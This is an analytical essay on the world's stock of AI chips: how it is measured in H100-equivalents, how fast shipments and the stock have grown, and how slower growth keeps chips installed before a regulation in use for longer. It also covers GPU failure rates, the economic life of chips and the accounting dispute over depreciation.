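# Slower growth in AI compute and the lasting weight of chips already installed

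## The world's AI chips and how fast they accumulate

AI compute is the computing power of chips built for artificial intelligence. Companies buy these chips by the million and run them in data centres for years, so the computing power in use at any date comes from several years of purchases. The chip stock is all AI chips installed and able to run at a given date, weighted by computing power. While deliveries more than double every year, the newest chips soon provide more computing power than all earlier chips combined, but when growth slows, older chips keep a large share of the stock for longer. This matters for regulation because most rules on AI chips apply only to chips shipped after the rules take effect. Growth has been very fast since 2022, but weak returns on AI or a shortage of finance, electricity or factory capacity could slow it late this decade.

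An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised in doing many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model and running the finished model (inference) consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. AI chips are far more effective for this work than the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a published scenario of AI development. Nvidia is the largest seller, with its Hopper and Blackwell generations. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPU and Trainium, while AMD sells Instinct chips and Huawei sells Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research organisation that measures the inputs to AI development, puts the power draw of one chip at about 1,000 watts and the price of Nvidia's H100, the flagship of 2022, at $34,000.

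There is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other processors, and analysts define AI chips differently. AI 2027 counts every chip above a technical threshold set just below Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2021. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the figures below, instead tracks the main AI products of the largest designers. It excludes chips from smaller firms, chips for self-driving cars, and gaming cards, which some AI practitioners also use.

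### Adding up unlike chips

A plain count of chips would mislead, because a Blackwell chip does several times the work of an A100. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. By the same rule, an A100 counts as about 0.3, Nvidia's Blackwell B200 as about 2.5, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, as only 0.15. Epoch chose 8-bit precision for the numbers in the calculation because AI companies now widely use that format. Another precision would mostly give similar ratios, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

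The H100e unit compares chips by their specifications on paper. Two chips with equal peak speed can differ in memory, in how fast they move data and in how stable their software is. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion works best for training, where raw calculation is usually the bottleneck. For inference, a chip's actual performance can differ greatly from its rating. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models on long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6× in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6×. New chips evidently add more capacity for agentic inference than their H100e ratings suggest, so a breakdown of the stock by age in H100e will overstate how much the older chips contribute to it.

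### The size of the stock

Shipments are the computing power of the AI chips delivered in a given period. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the year's shipments, minus retirements. A chip counts as retired only when it leaves use for good, because it failed or is no longer profitable to run, so a chip that is resold and used elsewhere remains in the stock.

The two quantities are easy to tell apart in the chip-by-chip table Epoch AI published in January 2026. Its central estimates add up to the following.

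| Period | Shipped in the period (million H100e) | Shipped since the start of 2022 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| January to September 2025 | 9.7 | 16.5 |

The table's early rows are a little low because they cover only Nvidia and Google. Even so, the stock was young. Of the 16.5 million H100e delivered by the end of September 2025, 11.6 million, or 70 per cent, had shipped in the previous twelve months.

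Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the cumulative total at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. (The five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million individual chips by then, but the match is a coincidence, because many weak chips offset fewer strong ones.) Not all of these chips were running, because a delivered chip still needs a rack, cooling and a power connection. If chips start running three months after they are sold, those running at the end of 2025 were the ones sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a six-month delay, the figure drops to about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, which supports the shorter delay. But Nvidia may book a sale before the data centre's owner has received the chips, which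 would lengthen the delay. Nobody has counted the running chips directly, but 16 million H100e is a reasonable central estimate.

Cumulative sales had probably reached around 40 million H100e by the autumn of 2026. This is a rough projection from growth rates, not a count. It uses Epoch AI's findings from November 2026, including the sales data it updated on 24 November. If the 2.6× growth in 8-bit capacity applies to the cumulative total, the 16.5 million H100e of September 2025 became about 43 million by September 2026. If quarterly sales instead grew at 2.5× a year from about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, the total rose from 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 39 million. Venkat Somala and Josh You of Epoch estimate that Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than all recorded shipments in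 2022 and 2023 combined.

These totals are estimates, because most chip companies do not publish unit sales. As its *Methodology* describes, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's estimates were 4.3 million for Hopper, which is slightly high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, which is about 15 per cent low.

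Estimates for other designers are based on weaker evidence, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records some large corrections. In March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes. That removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, under 4 per cent of the world total. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36 per cent, mainly because it now assumed that Google had moved to newer generations sooner. That correction changed the estimated age of the stock as well as its size.

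Epoch also doesn't account for chips being retired. It considers the effect small while deliveries are growing so fast, and this is a fair simplification for the years up to 2026. If growth slows, the simplification would be less accurate, because chips due for retirement would make up a larger share of the total.

### How fast it has grown

Epoch AI has published several growth rates within one year, which differ mainly because they cover different periods. In January 2026 it reported growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.7× to 4.1×), or a doubling about every seven months. Epoch presented this as growth in total computing capacity, but it is a growth rate for shipments, because it comes from an exponential trend fitted to the H100e sold in each quarter.

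In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that quarterly shipments rose roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The January table supports the 2023 figure, with shipments of about 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and about 0.53 million in the last quarter of 2023. A single trend starting in 2022 gives 3.3× because it combines that surge with the slower growth afterwards. The 2.5× rate is the better starting point for forecasts, because the surge began from a very small base that no longer exists.

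Growth in the stock of chips can slow for a few years even if shipments keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, while the capacity newly installed that year was 2.7 times that of 2024. The stock grew faster because the surge had made shipments large relative to the existing stock, with about 13 million H100e added to fewer than 7 million. If shipments now grew by exactly 2.5× every year and no chips retired, the stock would grow about 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027, and would then settle towards 2.5×.

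It is uncertain whether deliveries themselves have begun to slow further. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The dip may also reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so the data did not include its most powerful new product. Quarterly growth also varies widely. Growth of 2.5× a year corresponds to about 26 per cent a quarter, but in the January table shipments rose 43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, as Blackwell sales rose sharply, then 12 per cent and 28 per cent in the next two quarters. With only about ten quarters of data since the start of 2024, a real but moderate slowdown would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

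The 2.5× growth comes from increases in both the number of chips and the computing power of each. Epoch AI reports that the performance of a single AI chip has risen about 1.6× a year since 2015. If that rate still holds, the number of chips must be rising by a similar factor. In a recent quarter, Broadcom's deliveries of Google's TPUs rose about 65 per cent in units but doubled in total computing power, because the mix shifted towards more powerful chips. A limit on how many chips factories can make would therefore slow growth in computing power but not stop it, as long as chip designs keep improving.

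### The case for continued growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, argues in the most detail that the trend will last. It projects that exponential growth in computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy use will continue until 2030. It projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3× a year, through more and better chips. That is somewhat below the 2.5× since measured for shipments, but it would still multiply the stock about 64 times over five years.

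The paper takes the recent trend as its baseline and examines whether anything is strong enough to break it. It argues that more computing power has reliably produced more capable AI, which earns more money to pay for the next round of chips. Revenue at the leading AI companies had been tripling each year, a pace that would carry it past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and a technology that raised productivity across the whole economy would be worth trillions. Text written by people may run short as training material, but images, video and text generated by AI could fill the gap. The largest training runs will need gigawatts of electricity, which companies can ease by spreading the work over several sites, and AI data centres as a whole would reach about 1.2 per cent of world electricity demand. The paper finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030.

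They name three causes of deviation that they find most credible. The first is a change in how society directs AI development, through a turn in investor sentiment or tight regulation. The second is a supply bottleneck in chips or energy. The third is a shift in how AI gets made, especially if AI systems take over a substantial part of AI research, which could speed growth up. Investor sentiment, chips and energy correspond to three of the four constraints that could slow growth late in the decade. The fourth, weak returns, is not listed separately, but the whole argument depends on returns staying strong, because each round of investment relies on income from the one before. If AI companies' revenue stopped tripling, the projection would lose its main support even with ample power and factory space.

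The trend-based method has worked well over short periods, and more than a year of data since publication matches the projection. It is less useful for predicting when a trend will end. Epoch AI has since become more cautious. In May 2026 it pointed out that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and was not guaranteed to keep growing rapidly after 2026. That essay is mostly about the leading developers, whose computing power has grown about 4× a year, faster than the world's total. They can keep outpacing the total only until they use most of the world's chips. Epoch also said that the stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. A slowdown would therefore most likely mean that the stock keeps growing, but more slowly.

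### Rules that reach only new chips

A rule on new chips is a law, licence condition or built-in safeguard that applies only to chips shipped after it takes effect. Such rules usually miss older chips because they act at the point of sale or manufacture. The US export controls of October 2022 on advanced AI chips for China, for example, require an exporter to get permission before a chip leaves. Nvidia had been selling the A100 since June 2020, and the controls did not remove those already in Chinese data centres. Nvidia then designed two chips to fit within the limits, the A800 and the H800. Washington barred these too in October 2023, but by then chips totalling about 155,000 H100e had shipped, according to Epoch AI's January figures. The same happened with the H20, which Washington restricted in April 2025 after about another 220,000 H100e had shipped. The government partly relaxed the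 rules later that year. A safeguard inside the chip also misses older chips, because a manufacturer can add a circuit only to chips it has yet to make.

A hypothetical rule covers every AI chip shipped anywhere in the world from 1 January 2028. In this example, the chip stock on that day is 100 units. If the stock has grown steadily at 2.5× a year, no chips retire and installation takes no time, then the stock a year earlier was 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 units, and the other 60 shipped during 2027. All 100 units are pre-control chips, meaning they shipped before the rule began, so it does not cover them. Their share of the stock in later years, the pre-control share, depends on how much computing power ships from 2028 onwards and how soon the old chips retire.

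## How slower growth makes the chip stock older

A short formula gives the pre-control share for any year after the rule begins, starting from the example's 100 units on 1 January 2028. Let G be the factor by which the stock multiplies each year, after subtracting retirements. The stock is then 100 × G after one year, 100 × G × G after two, and 100 × G^T after T years. Let R be the fraction of the pre-control chips, by computing power, that still run after T years. Their computing power is then 100 × R, and their share of the stock is

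pre-control share = (100 × R) ÷ (100 × G^T) = R ÷ G^T

The starting size cancels out, so the result holds equally for a stock of 100 units and one of 100 million H100e.

If no chips retire, R equals 1 and the share falls only because new chips dilute the old ones. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, the share drops to 40 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6.4 per cent after three. It reaches 10 per cent when the stock has grown tenfold, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln G years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2.5× a year, that is 2.303 ÷ 0.916, or about 2.5 years.

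| Growth of the stock per year | Share after 1 year | Share after 3 years | Share after 5 years | Years until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 40% | 6.4% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 2× | 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 3.3 |
| 1.5× | 67% | 30% | 13% | 5.7 |
| 1.3× | 77% | 46% | 27% | 8.8 |

As growth slows, the waiting time rises slowly at first and then steeply. If a forecaster expects the stock to grow 2.5× a year and it grows 2.3×, the installed chips' share falls to 10 per cent three months later than expected. If the forecast is 1.5× and the outcome is 1.3×, the growth factor is off by the same 0.2, but the delay is about three years. Growth forecasts therefore need to be much more precise when growth is slow.

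Some ways of measuring the chip stock also depend on fast growth. Epoch AI says that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if chips lasted for ever. This is true if the stock grows 2.5× a year, when chips up to two years old provide 84 per cent of it. At 1.3× they would provide 41 per cent. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) similarly starts its count of Nvidia chips in 2022 because sales have grown quickly and a chip typically lasts perhaps three to six years. If no chips retired, a database that went back only four years would miss under 3 per cent of a stock growing at 2.5× a year, but 35 per cent of one growing at 1.3×.

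Retirement also matters more when growth is slow. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the remaining pre-control chips are retired each year while the total stock still grows at the stated rate. Their share of the stock then falls to 10 per cent after 2.3 years instead of 2.5 at 2.5× growth, and after 6.3 years instead of 8.8 at 1.3×.

The formula needs some care here, because G already includes retirements. If old chips retire and the stock still grows at 1.3×, buyers must have bought extra chips to replace them. When a shortage fixes the number of new chips, nobody can buy those extras, and retirement shrinks the whole stock along with its older part. It is then safer to add up the units directly:

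pre-control share = surviving pre-control chips ÷ (surviving pre-control chips + surviving newer chips)

### The average age of a chip

The growth rate also sets the mean age of the stock. Suppose the stock has grown at a steady rate for a long time and no chips have retired. Any chip that is now more than three years old was already there three years ago, when the stock was G^3 times smaller. The fraction of the stock older than three years is therefore 1 ÷ G^3, and the fraction older than any age a is 1 ÷ G^a. The mean of a set of ages equals the area under the curve that gives, for each age, the fraction of the set older than it. Here the area is

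mean age = ∫ G^(−a) da, from 0 to infinity, = 1 ÷ ln G

The same result follows from two opposing effects on the average age. Each chip gets a year older every year, which raises the average. New chips arrive with an age of zero, which lowers it, and the effect is larger when they make up a larger share of the stock. The average stays constant when the two effects balance, which happens at 1 ÷ ln G years.

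The mean age is about 1.1 years at 2.5× growth, 2.5 years at 1.5× and 3.8 years at 1.3×. The median is lower in each case, because a small number of very old chips raises the mean. Half the computing power is less than nine months old at 2.5× and less than 2.6 years old at 1.3×.

The same relationship holds in human populations. If two countries have the same death rates at every age but one has grown faster for decades, the faster-growing country has the younger population because its births increase faster from year to year. Similarly, a chip stock can become much older when growth slows, even if each chip lasts as long as before.

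Economists find the same effect in buildings and machinery, whose average age rises when investment slows. In some growth models, called vintage models, new technology enters the economy only as part of new machines, so an invention spreads no faster than firms add or replace machines. A rule that applies only to new chips spreads through the chip stock in the same way, so the age of the stock shows how far the rule has reached.

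### Why the stock reacts late

The mean-age formula applies to a stock that has grown at a constant rate for a long time. After a sudden slowdown, the mean age takes years to reach its new level. Even if all shipments stopped, it would rise by at most one year per year, unless younger chips retired before older ones.

In the example, 60 units shipped during 2027. If shipments stay at 60 a year from 2028 onwards, the stock keeps growing, but its growth rate falls gradually. It grows 1.6× in the first year, from 100 to 160 units, then 1.38× in the second and 1.27× in the third. The table compares this with the reference path, on which shipments keep growing 2.5× a year, to 150 units in 2028, 375 in 2029 and so on. No chips retire in either case.

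| Start of year | Stock, flat shipments | Growth over the past year | Pre-control share, flat shipments | Stock, reference path | Pre-control share, reference path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 2.5× | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 2029 | 160 | 1.60× | 63% | 250 | 40% |
| 2030 | 220 | 1.38× | 45% | 625 | 16% |
| 2031 | 280 | 1.27× | 36% | 1,563 | 6.4% |
| 2032 | 340 | 1.21× | 29% | 3,906 | 2.6% |
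| 2033 | 400 | 1.18× | 25% | 9,766 | 1.0% |

The early growth is a result of the boom. Without retirements, a year's growth depends on the ratio of its shipments to the stock at the start of the year. After years of growth at 2.5×, the latest year's shipments make up 60 per cent of the stock, so repeating them gives growth of 1.6×. If the stock had been growing at 1.3× before 2028, only 23 of its 100 units would have shipped in 2027, and repeating those shipments would have given 1.23×. For the stock in the example to grow by just 1.3× in 2028, shipments would have to fall to 30 units, half the 2027 level.

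This makes a forecast of "1.3× growth" ambiguous. If the stock grows at 1.3× from the first day, the pre-control share is 46 per cent after three years. If shipments grow at 1.3× instead, they come to 78, 101 and 132 units in the first three years, which brings the stock to 411 units and the share to 24 per cent. Most forecasts of financing, power or factory output are about how much buyers can add in a year, so they apply to shipments. Using such a forecast in R ÷ G^T as if it described the stock would nearly double the estimated share.

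Shipments also rise within each year of a boom, so December's deliveries are much larger than January's. On the growth path in the example, about 20 of the 60 units shipped in 2027 went out in the last quarter, a pace of 82 a year. Flat shipments of 60 a year are therefore about a quarter below the pace at the end of 2027. If shipments held at that final pace instead, the pre-control share after three years would be 29 per cent rather than 36.

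The mean age on the flat path rises from 1.1 years at the start of 2028 to 1.5 a year later and 2.4 after three years. On the reference path it stays at 1.1.

A boom also delays retirements. Of the 100 pre-control units, 84 shipped in 2026 or 2027, so few are close to retirement when the rule begins. If every chip ran for exactly six years, the pre-control share on the flat path would still be 26 per cent at the start of 2032, compared with 29 per cent if no chips were retired. The share would then fall to 17 per cent a year later and to zero at the start of 2034, as the large deliveries of 2026 and 2027 were retired. Real chips retire at different ages, so the drop would be more gradual, but it would still come late. Similarly, human populations keep growing for decades after birth rates fall, partly because few of their members are old.

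### Nvidia's chips from 2017 to 2024

Epoch AI's historical series offers a real stock to compare with this arithmetic. It tracks the computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips by generation up to the end of 2024. Epoch divides Nvidia's revenue among generations according to the chips it can identify in a database of AI supercomputers. The database covers only about a fifth of sales, so the split assumes that the other four-fifths had a similar mix. The series measures 16-bit speed and leaves out Google's TPUs and other makers' chips. On this measure, total computing power grew about 2.3× a year from 2019 (90 per cent confidence interval: 2.2× to 2.5×).

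In the fourth quarter of 2022, Nvidia's installed chips could perform about 0.85 × 10^21 operations per second. Two years later the total was 3.9 × 10^21. The chips from 2022 made up about 22 per cent of that total if they all still ran, and slightly less if some had failed. With growth of 2.3× a year, the formula gives a similar share of 1 ÷ 2.3^2, or 19 per cent.

A smooth growth rate describes the age of the stock well over two or three years but poorly over a single year, because new generations of chips arrive in waves. Nvidia's stock grew only 1.7× in 2023, when the new Hopper chips were just arriving in data centres, and then 2.7× in 2024. Chips from 2022 still made up 60 per cent of the total at the end of 2023, whereas steady growth at 2.3× would have left them at 43 per cent.

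The wave is visible in the shares of the three main generations: Volta, its successor Ampere (which includes the A100), and Hopper (which includes the H100).

| Fourth quarter of | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 96% | – | – |
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | – |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | – |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | – |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Epoch AI concludes that a chip generation tends to fall below half of the total about four years after its introduction. Volta enters the series at the start of 2017 and drops below half in the third quarter of 2021. Ampere enters in the second quarter of 2020 and drops below half in the first quarter of 2024.

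Four years is much longer than the formula's halving time, which is about ten months when the stock grows 2.3× a year. The difference arises because Nvidia keeps selling a generation for years after introducing it, which keeps the generation's share up. The formula applies only once no more of the old chips arrive. Volta's installed computing power levelled off in the first quarter of 2021, at 63 per cent of the total, and three quarters later its share was 33 per cent. Ampere's levelled off in the second quarter of 2023, at 82 per cent, and a year later its share was 38 per cent. Both shares halved in roughly the ten months that the formula predicts. This shorter period is the relevant one for a rule on new chips, because the rule covers every chip shipped after its start date, even if the design is old.

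Nearly all of the decline in Volta's share came from dilution. Its computing power fell by only about a quarter between early 2021 and the end of 2024, while Nvidia's total grew 22-fold. The shares in the table support the claim that growth dilutes older chips, but they are weaker evidence of how long chips last. Epoch's method assumes that chips last five years on average and subtracts those that should have failed. Yet the published figure for Volta does not change between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, when the typical Volta chip was about five years old and failures should have been common.

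Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic to estimate how far resold chips could distort its series, since a chip that moves to a second data centre might be counted twice. It calculates that if growth is 2.3× a year and the average chip stays in its first data centre for three years, second-hand chips can make up at most 1 ÷ 2.3^3, or about one-twelfth, of the total. If growth slowed to 1.3× a year, the limit would rise to 46 per cent, and double counting, a minor problem when growth is fast, could become a serious one.

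### The newest sales data

The Nvidia series ends just before Blackwell arrived, but Epoch's sales table of January 2026 covers all the large makers up to the end of September 2025. Chips sold by the end of September 2024 made up 30 per cent of the total computing power sold by then, and the 1.04 million H100e sold by the end of September 2023 made up 6 per cent.

Both figures are somewhat low, because Epoch AI's table leaves out the other makers' chips from before 2024. Counting only Nvidia and Google throughout gives 30 per cent after one year and 8 per cent after two. The table also has nothing from before 2022. The older Nvidia series puts the stock at the end of 2021 at roughly 0.33 million H100e, and adding those chips raises the shares to 32 and 10 per cent. (The two datasets do not match perfectly. The older series shows nearly twice as much Nvidia computing power arriving in 2022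 as the sales table does, so the true shares could be a little higher still.)

If the stock had grown at 2.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for shipments since 2024, the shares would have been 40 and 16 per cent. The actual stock was younger because, after the surge of 2023, it was still growing faster than shipments. Including chips from before 2022, the stock of Nvidia and Google chips grew about 3.2× in the year to September 2024 and 3.1× the year after. Strong early sales of Blackwell account for part of the second figure.

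Growth in the stock comes close to growth in shipments only in the most recent data, Epoch AI's figure of 2.6× from November 2026. The slowdown in early 2024 therefore took more than two years to take full effect on the stock, even though shipments were still more than doubling each year. If the 2.6× applies to the whole stock, chips more than a year old now provide about 38 per cent of its computing power, compared with 30–32 per cent in September 2025.

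That share depends on what the chips are used for. For agentic inference, where the same Epoch analysis estimated growth at 4.6×, chips more than a year old provide only about 1 ÷ 4.6, or 22 per cent, of the capacity.

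## How long installed chips stay in use

The share R ÷ G^T depends on how long chips last, because R is the fraction of pre-control chips still running after T years. A chip's lifespan can be defined in three ways. Its physical life ends when it fails permanently. Its economic life ends when it costs more to run than it earns. Its frontier life ends when developers stop training leading models on it, though it may stay in the stock for years doing other work.

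### Failures and repairs

Chips in large clusters constantly develop faults, but nearly all can be repaired. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 serious errors, or about 13 per chip per year. Such errors can stop a user's job, and engineers often have to reset the chip or restart its server. Yet the operators replaced only four A100s, or one for every 3,700 errors, all because they no longer started up. The H100s had 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two after memory faults.

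Memory faults show why so few errors permanently disable a chip. An A100 or H100 has spare rows of memory, and when a row goes bad, the chip switches to a spare at its next reset. In one case, the repair took a server out of service for 19 hours before it could accept new jobs again. The fault becomes permanent only if the spares run out or the chip repeatedly fails to switch to one.

The replacements amount to 0.4 per cent of the A100s and 0.8 per cent of the H100s per year. With so few replacements, the true rates could, through chance alone, be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent for the A100s and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s. Delta's chips also ran under fairly light strain, with liquid cooling and average utilisation of 51 and 41 per cent. The figures exclude the initial test period, when the operators replaced faulty hardware. Error rates showed no clear trend over the two and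 a half years, but that is too short to show how chips behave after many years of use.

Studies of AI training usually count interruptions instead of lost chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) followed 24,000 A100s at Meta for 11 months, tracking failed jobs and failed health checks. A server that fails a check stops taking jobs until engineers fix it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is about 18 failures a year per 100 chips, but a failure does not necessarily destroy a chip.

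A widely repeated annual failure rate of 9 per cent comes from mistaking stoppages in training for chips that need replacing. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the figure to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips stopped the run 148 times and faults in their memory stopped it another 72 times. At that rate, a year would bring about nine stoppages per 100 chips, but most of the stoppages did not require a new chip.

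The longest record, from the supercomputer Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is less reassuring. Titan ran on an older generation of Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. In *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of 19,319 of those chips, the first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the machine for 1,127 chips and an uncorrectable memory error for 3,093, together 22 per cent of the chips studied. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that both faults were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit board and often led to replacement.

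Cooling made a large difference to how long chips lasted on Titan. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom, and chips near the top failed more often. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the published survival curves as showing that more than 95 per cent of chips in the best-cooled third of the machine survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90 per cent in the lowest positions to just over 60 per cent in the highest.

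| Chips | Number | Period | Event counted | Events per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s in Delta | 448 | 895 days | Chip replaced | 0.4 |
| H100s in Delta | 608 | 146 days | Chip replaced | 0.8 |
| H100s training Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | Run stopped by a fault in a chip or its memory | 9 |
| Titan's chips | 19,319 | Nearly 7 years | First failure of a kind that often led to replacement | Roughly 4 |

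*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that chips wear out at a much higher rate, 0.3 a year, based on an average time to failure of 2.8 years in the Titan data. At that rate, about five in six of Titan's chips would have failed within six years, far more than the 22 per cent that *SSH-Net* counts. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the chips that failed.

Another popular claim, that AI chips under heavy load last "three years at most", has even weaker support. Goedecke traces it to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect, apparently from a paid interview for investors. The architect gave an estimate but no data.

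The assumed failure rate affects the result in the example of a rule that begins in 2028. Suppose shipments stay flat at 60 units a year and newer chips fail at the same rate as older ones. If 1 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year, 95 of the 100 pre-control units still run at the start of 2033 and make up 25 per cent of the stock, the same share as with no failures. At 30 per cent a year, 17 units still run and make up about 11 per cent. The measured replacement rates are far closer to 1 per cent, so failures alone will remove few pre-control chips in the first five years.

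### When a working chip stops paying

Most chips will probably leave the stock because they no longer pay. The original price of a chip has no bearing on this decision, since switching the chip off doesn't bring the money back. The owner keeps a paid-for chip while

income − power − space − upkeep > gain from putting a newer chip in the same place

The gain on the right-hand side is the newer chip's income minus its running costs and its purchase cost, with the purchase cost spread over the chip's life. If the owner has room for both chips, this gain is zero because installing the new one doesn't require removing the old one. The gain matters when space or electricity is scarce.

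In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) argues that such a decision should depend on a chip's value in use, meaning the cash it will help the owner's business earn. Outsiders can't see this value, but rental prices give a rough idea of it. Zeoli reports that A100s rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026. He estimates running costs of about 5 cents an hour for power, enough for half a kilowatt-hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 36 cents an hour for data centre space.

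Suppose an owner rents out an A100 at the lowest of these prices for 70 per cent of the year, or 6,132 hours, but pays for the space all year.

| Item | Calculation | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rental income | 6,132 × $1.02 | 6,255 |
| Power | 6,132 × $0.05 | −307 |
| Space | 8,760 × $0.36 | −3,154 |
| Left over | | 2,794 |

Repair and staff costs would reduce this somewhat. The chip covers the cost of its power and space as long as it rents for more than 56 cents an hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that threshold only to 61 cents, so for an old chip the cost of space matters far more than the price of power.

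A100 rents have fallen by about 18 per cent a year since Amazon first offered the chip at $4.10 an hour in 2020. If that continued, rents at the bottom of the current range would reach 56 cents in three years, and those in the middle would take a little over four. The oldest A100s would then be nine or ten years old. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, which suggests that its customer expects them to be useful until at least then.

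The result can change if a newer chip needs the same space. H100s rented for $2.75 an hour on the spot market in September 2026, while one-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March. Zeoli puts the price of an H100 bought in 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Over five years, with 10 per cent interest on the average balance, that comes to $10,000 a year. After that expense and the same running costs as the A100, a new H100 would clear about $3,400 a year at the spot price and $950 at the contract price. Only the spot-price figure is more than an A100 clears at the lowest current rent. At the highest current rent, an A100 clears about $6,200 and would stay in either case. A chip newer than the H100 could do more work in the same space, which would strengthen the case for replacement.

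Rents can also rise. The rent on one-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38 per cent in five months as demand grew faster than supply. A chip's economic life can therefore lengthen after purchase.

The age at which cloud companies stop renting out a chip design also gives some indication of its economic life. According to Zeoli, two of them withdrew Nvidia's K80 about seven years after its launch, Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight, and Google withdrew the P100 after nine. Nvidia also dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025. These ages count from the design's launch, so a chip bought two years later was two years younger when withdrawn. Some of the withdrawn chips may also have been used elsewhere afterwards.

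### The dispute over depreciation

Depreciation is the accounting practice of spreading a machine's cost over its expected life. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to a company's reported expenses if the company assumes the chip will last four years, and $5,000 if it assumes eight. A longer assumed life therefore raises reported profits in the early years.

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes how large technology firms went from writing off their servers over three or four years to five or six. But in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, and took charges of about $920 million on equipment it retired early. Meta, by contrast, extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* attributes $2.6 billion of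 Meta's $60.5 billion in 2025 earnings to this change.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called extending the assumed lives of computers "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that these extensions would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reports that he objected to the firms assuming longer lives while buying Nvidia products with two-to-three-year cycles.

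Nvidia responded with a seven-page memo to analysts that named Burry, according to The American Bazaar. By Dubach's summary, the memo's main point on depreciation is that customers still make heavy use of A100s released in 2020. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reports that Burry stood by his analysis.

Analysts also replied. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports that the research firm Alpine Macro gave three reasons why older chips hold their value. Better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, inference often doesn't need the latest hardware, and Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. Cooper argues that two firms may reasonably assume different lives for the same chip if they plan to replace it at different times. A firm that assumes too long a life will have to report higher depreciation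 or a loss later. That discourages firms from exaggerating how long their chips will last, but the correction may come only after years of overstated profits.

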